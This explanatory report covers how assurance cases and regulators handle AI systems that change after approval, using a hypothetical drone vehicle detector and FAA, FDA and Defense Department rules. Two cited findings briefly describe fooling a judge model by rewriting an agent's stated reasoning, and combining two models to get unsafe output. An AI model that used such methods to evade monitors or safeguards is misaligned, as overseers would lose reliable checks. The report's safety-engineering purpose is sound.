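An assessor who is 95% sure of each of five sub-claims may be only 75% sure that all five are true. Extra evidence for a sub-claim can raise confidence in it. If two tests each have a 10% chance of passing a bad detector, and their errors are independent, both will pass it only 1% of the time. But if the same people labelled the data for both tests, and there is a 4% chance that their labels hide the fault, both tests will miss it at least 4% of the time. Assessors seldom have good estimates of these probabilities. In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense lists calculating overall confidence as one of the difficulties of assurance cases.

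### What retraining breaks

Suppose the developers retrain the detector because it keeps missing a new type of truck. Sub-claim 5 no longer holds, because the file on the drone doesn't match the one in the test records. The image and flight scores apply to the old detector. The survey of local conditions and the evidence that a 90% detection rate is enough are still valid.

The team can repair part of the case without new flights by running the new version on the 2,000 images and on the recorded flight video. Replaying the video works because the detector doesn't steer the drone, so the camera would have recorded the same scenes whichever version was running. A new version of a network that flies the aircraft might have taken a different route, and the recording would not show the scenes along it.

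Sub-claim 4 takes more work. The analysts learned to reject the old version's false alarms, which were mostly rocks. If the new version makes fewer false alarms but mistakes civilian water tankers for fuel trucks, the analysts may accept more of the false alarms. Testers can find out only by repeating the exercise with people.

A change in the enemy's behaviour breaks a different link. If the enemy starts to hang nets over its vehicles, the test images no longer match the conditions of use, even though the detector's file still matches the records. Configuration control can therefore detect retraining, but it can't detect this change.

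### AMLAS and UL 4600

A team doesn't have to invent the structure of a case. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method in 2021 called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. The Department of Defense recommends it in the September guidebook. The method has six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument:

1. Describe what the learned component does in the larger system and how it could contribute to a hazard.
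2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, such as a minimum detection rate.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way the team trained it.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not seen.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements once it is part of the system.

The detector's case above omits some of this work. It has no argument about the training data, for example, so a reviewer could not tell whether the detector had learned to recognise vehicles by the tracks they leave in sand. AMLAS mainly concerns models trained before release. After retraining, a team has to repeat the process from the third stage or earlier.

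UL 4600 is an American safety standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, first published in 2020. It requires a developer to write a safety case (an assurance case about safety) that addresses the standard's long lists of hazards and common mistakes. It also calls for independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark or a required number of test miles.

Its most useful idea for systems that change is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that can show a claim in the case is false. For example, the squadron could check a random sample of video each week and count the vehicles the detector missed. If the detector consistently misses more than 10%, the claim about its detection rate in use is false. Developers who use these indicators have to choose the drift-monitoring measurements in advance and link each one to the claim it could disprove.

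### Narrower claims, expiry conditions and owners

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 test practices for *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They see the argument as the main weakness of an assurance case for AI agents. Testers can state claims and collect evidence as before, but they struggle to show that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in the field. The researchers therefore recommend claims narrow enough to defend.

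One such claim is that the agent is trustworthy for a single role, such as planning, in a stated context. Developers of driverless cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance, because an adversary is trying to change it.

Another is that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when its final answer looks fine. This requires a record of each step and a judge to assess it. The judge can be a second language model, but that model needs testing too. The review cites an experiment in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised a judge model's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

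A third claim is that software checks an agent's most serious actions against written rules before those actions take effect. Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, some researchers propose guaranteeing only that the agent will follow the rules with at least a stated probability.

A claim that holds for each agent alone may not hold for a team of them. In another experiment that the review cites, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The review suggests reopening the assurance case whenever an agent joins the team or the team's structure changes.

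Some uncertainty will remain. Richard and colleagues want officials to manage it with expiry conditions and named owners, but give little detail about either. For the detector, these might be as follows.

| Evidence | Expires when | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Image test | The model file changes | The developer's test lead |
| Survey of conditions | Twelve months pass, or intelligence reports new camouflage | The squadron's intelligence officer |
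| Exercise with analysts | The false alarms change in kind, or half the analysts have left | The training officer |

If no owner is named, the intelligence officer may hear about the nets on the first day but never learn that an assurance case depended on their absence. The expiry date is a cruder safeguard against changes that nobody reports.

For systems whose stored memory changes in use, the review suggests keeping a "frozen reference twin", a copy with the certified model, settings and starting memory. Operators would periodically give the twin a sample of real mission inputs and compare its behaviour with that of the fielded system. A large enough difference would reopen the approval. Nobody has established how large the difference must be, and the review describes many of its proposed methods as preprint research without validation in command posts. A difference may also come from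 learning that the navy wants, rather than from a fault.

### The danger of arguing for what one already believes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised the best-known objection to assurance cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that engineers who are asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

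The standard example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case had missed key dangers and left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified". The people who prepared and accepted the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the fleet had flown for some 30 years.

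One reply is independent review by people who gain nothing from approval, as UL 4600 requires. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written mainly by the people responsible for the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would start from the dangers.

Another reply is to put the doubts in writing. The Department of Defense asks teams to document and answer "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. For the detector, one defeater is that the enemy may use nets. If the team has no answer, it has to narrow the claim to vehicles without nets, and the commander then knows what the approval leaves out. This works only if the team lists serious doubts. A team that wants approval can list weak ones that it knows how to answer, and an independent reviewer can't add a danger that nobody has thought of.

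There is little evidence that assurance cases improve safety. Leveson found that most papers on the subject gave opinions or advice on writing a case and offered no data on whether cases work. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. It also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and rewrote other rules in the same period, so later changes in accident figures can't be attributed to safety cases alone. The Department of Defense warns that assurance cases take considerable time and money to develop and maintain, and that a case for a complex system can become hard to manage.

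An assurance case is best seen as a way to organise evidence and expose gaps. It can't make a system safe, and a long one doesn't show that anyone looked for problems.

### Four ways to approve a system that changes

Kapusta and colleagues argue that an AI system can be declared acceptable only if work continues to keep it acceptable, including new checks periodically or after particular events. Regulators can require this work in different ways.

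| Approach | What the official approves | Evidence that counts | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model and reapprove each version | One finished version | Tests and analysis of that version | Users keep a worse version while they wait |
| Approve a bounded plan of changes | The limits of future changes and the tests they must pass | The plan first, then each version's results | A bad version passes by luck, or small losses accumulate |
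| Approve the process that produces updates | The developer's methods | Audits and the record of earlier updates | A good process produces a bad version |
| Allow in-service learning within guards | The guard, the limits and the monitoring | Proofs and tests of the guard, plus service data | The system does harm without breaking a limit |

The approaches differ in who sees test results for a version before people depend on it. When each version needs approval, the approving official sees them. Under a plan or an approved process, the developer may be the only one who sees them. If the system learns in service, nobody can see full results beforehand, because the new version is already in use.

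### Civil aviation: approving a frozen version

Aviation regulators have started with frozen models. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA expects to extend existing methods of design approval to learned systems, with a fresh assessment for each new version. It treats learning systems as a separate and harder problem. The roadmap is a plan of work and does not itself bind manufacturers.

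The European regulator EASA drew a similar boundary in a 2024 concept paper, which covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval. From November 2025 into February 2026, EASA consulted on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal shows what EASA intends to ask for, but manufacturers can't yet use it as a settled basis for approval.

The detailed engineering method is supposed to come from a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing it together since 2019, and it was still a draft in 2025. Its first edition is meant to cover supervised models that developers train before release, so it would leave out in-service learning.

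Freezing a model makes its test results easier to use, but the regulator still has to decide how much to retest after an update. Under existing American and European rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else affecting airworthiness, and major otherwise. An engineer can usually classify a moved bracket from the drawings, but no one can classify a retrained runway detector from its new parameters, so the developer may have to run most of the tests just to find out which kind of change it is.

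Reapproval can also reduce safety by delaying fixes. If an update corrects a detector's known failure in fog and approval takes six months, pilots will fly with the fault for those six months. An operator can limit the harm by forbidding the detector's use in fog, but this works only when the fault is confined to a condition that the crew can recognise.

### Medical devices: approving a plan of changes

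The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer must normally file a new submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorised predetermined change control plans. A change that follows an authorised plan needs no new submission.

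The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users.

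Caption Guidance, one of the first AI devices with such a plan, helps people without ultrasound training take pictures of the heart. The software shows the user how to move the probe and captures an image when the view is good enough. In one trial, eight nurses used it to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle in 98.8% of the patients.

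When the FDA authorised the software in February 2020, it created a new class of device with its own special requirements. One is a protocol for future changes. The manufacturer has to state how large a change would have to be to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It also has to give the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis for testing smaller changes. A retrained version then goes through these steps:

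1. The manufacturer checks that the change is within the protocol. Better recognition of the same heart views could qualify, while guidance for a different organ would alter the intended use and need a new submission.
2. It tests the new version with the agreed metrics and methods.
3. If the version meets every acceptance criterion, the manufacturer records the results and releases it.
4. If the version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

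Stored scans can show whether a new version of the software recognises a good view. But the software's advice affects which image comes next, so stored scans can't show where a nurse would have moved the probe if the advice had been different. Convincing evidence for a change to the advice would need people and a live probe, or at least a simulator that responds to the probe's movement.

A plan can also have a statistical loophole if it lets a developer test many candidates. Suppose its test wrongly passes a harmful version 5% of the time. A developer who tests 20 harmful candidates has a 64% chance that at least one passes, since $1-0.95^{20}=0.64$. The plan should therefore require the developer to choose one candidate using other data before the final test, and to report every attempt.

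Small losses can also accumulate. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, a detector can fall from 94% to 84% over ten updates that all pass. Comparing each version with the originally approved one prevents this. Richard and colleagues describe the same danger in monitors that keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour, and recommend using a fixed reference alongside them.

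The FDA also tested the third approach, in a pilot programme called Pre-Cert that ran from 2017 to 2022. The agency explored whether it could assess software companies themselves and then review their products more lightly, and concluded that such a new system would require a change in the law. Statistical evidence for approving a process also builds up slowly, since it takes 18 harmless updates in a row to be 95% confident that the next will be harmless. The Department of Defense accordingly gives process evidence a modest role, advising that a developer's methods might help to reassure some of the people affected, depending on the programme and the participants' record.

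### Defence: retesting after a change

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. If a system needs senior review, officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The January 2023 version contains the retesting rules that the Department of Defense reproduced in its September 2025 guidebook.

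Any change made after the first operational tests must go through appropriate verification, validation and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not deteriorated. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also look for new "operating states" (the states of a simple weapon might be searching, tracking and engaging). The Pentagon's operational test director can order extra tests for each new or revised state. Changes to the rules for moving between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

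These triggers suit conventional software, whose states engineers can list. Retraining a target recogniser may keep the same three states and transition rules but change which vehicles cause the weapon to move from tracking to engaging. The general duty to check safety features still applies, but an official who looked only for new states could miss the update's most important effect.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data. The department therefore wants to change weapons quickly and check their safety after each change, which is possible only if the checks are also quick. Another provision requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. Hanging nets over vehicles could trigger this provision even if the software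 stayed the same.

The invented detector would probably fall outside the directive if it only helped analysts interpret video and had no part in a weapon system. The Department of Defense nevertheless recommends the directive's principles for all autonomous systems. It also cites a 2023 political declaration on military AI. Fifty-eight states have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not. For systems that learn or update continuously, the declaration calls for leaders to use processes such as monitoring to make sure critical safety features have not deteriorated.

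### What the 2025 guidebooks tell testers to do

The two guidebooks are advisory, but they give much more detail than the directive does on how to comply with it. The February guidebook covers AI components and the systems that contain them. In it, the Department of Defense tells testers to expect more test points than in a standard designed experiment, spread over a wider range of conditions, because a learned model may respond sharply to small changes. It also asks them to plan to repeat data preparation, training and testing, both before and after fielding. A programme therefore has to keep paying for test teams and equipment that it might once have given up.

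The same guidebook warns that a simulator validated for ordinary software needs further checks before engineers use it to test a learned model. The model may react to fine details in artificial images that people and ordinary software ignore. A simulated desert that looks convincing to a pilot might therefore give a misleading score for a vision network.

The September guidebook covers whole systems that act physically, such as drones and ground vehicles. The Department of Defense recommends building a single assurance argument from many sources, starting with small experiments and working up to operational tests. It also recommends isolating safety-critical code, such as flight control, so that developers can change other software with lighter testing. If flight control were isolated, the team might not have to retest it after retraining the detector, but they would still have to test how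 well the detector finds vehicles.

When a system keeps learning in service, the department advises testers to evaluate how well it adapts as well as how well it performs. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would have to find out whether this lesson was sensible and how it affects the vehicle's routes over other brown ground. A system can also forget how to handle rare but important situations while it adapts to common ones. A runtime guard may miss such changes because they don't necessarily break any of its limits, as when a vehicle takes a ten-mile detour around a ploughed field.

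The people who approve the system still have to make the hardest decision, which is whether a revised model needs validating again. The Department of Defense writes that this decision makes frequent retraining a particular burden on accreditation, the formal acceptance of a model for a stated use. A cautious programme can avoid the decision by rerunning its stored tests on every version, but it will still have to decide when to repeat the flights and the exercises with people, which cost far more.

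Purchasing rules give programme offices limited help with systems that change. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an invented AI programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software and compared it with a conventional software programme. The core rules supported frequent releases and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to manage a decline in its performance, or how to trace it to its data. Supplementary documents filled some of these gaps, but programme offices had to find and interpret them locally. The study examined documents, so it can't show how real offices cope. Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the software route designed for AI, with duties for retraining, managing performance decline and tracing data written into the plans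 that every programme must already produce.
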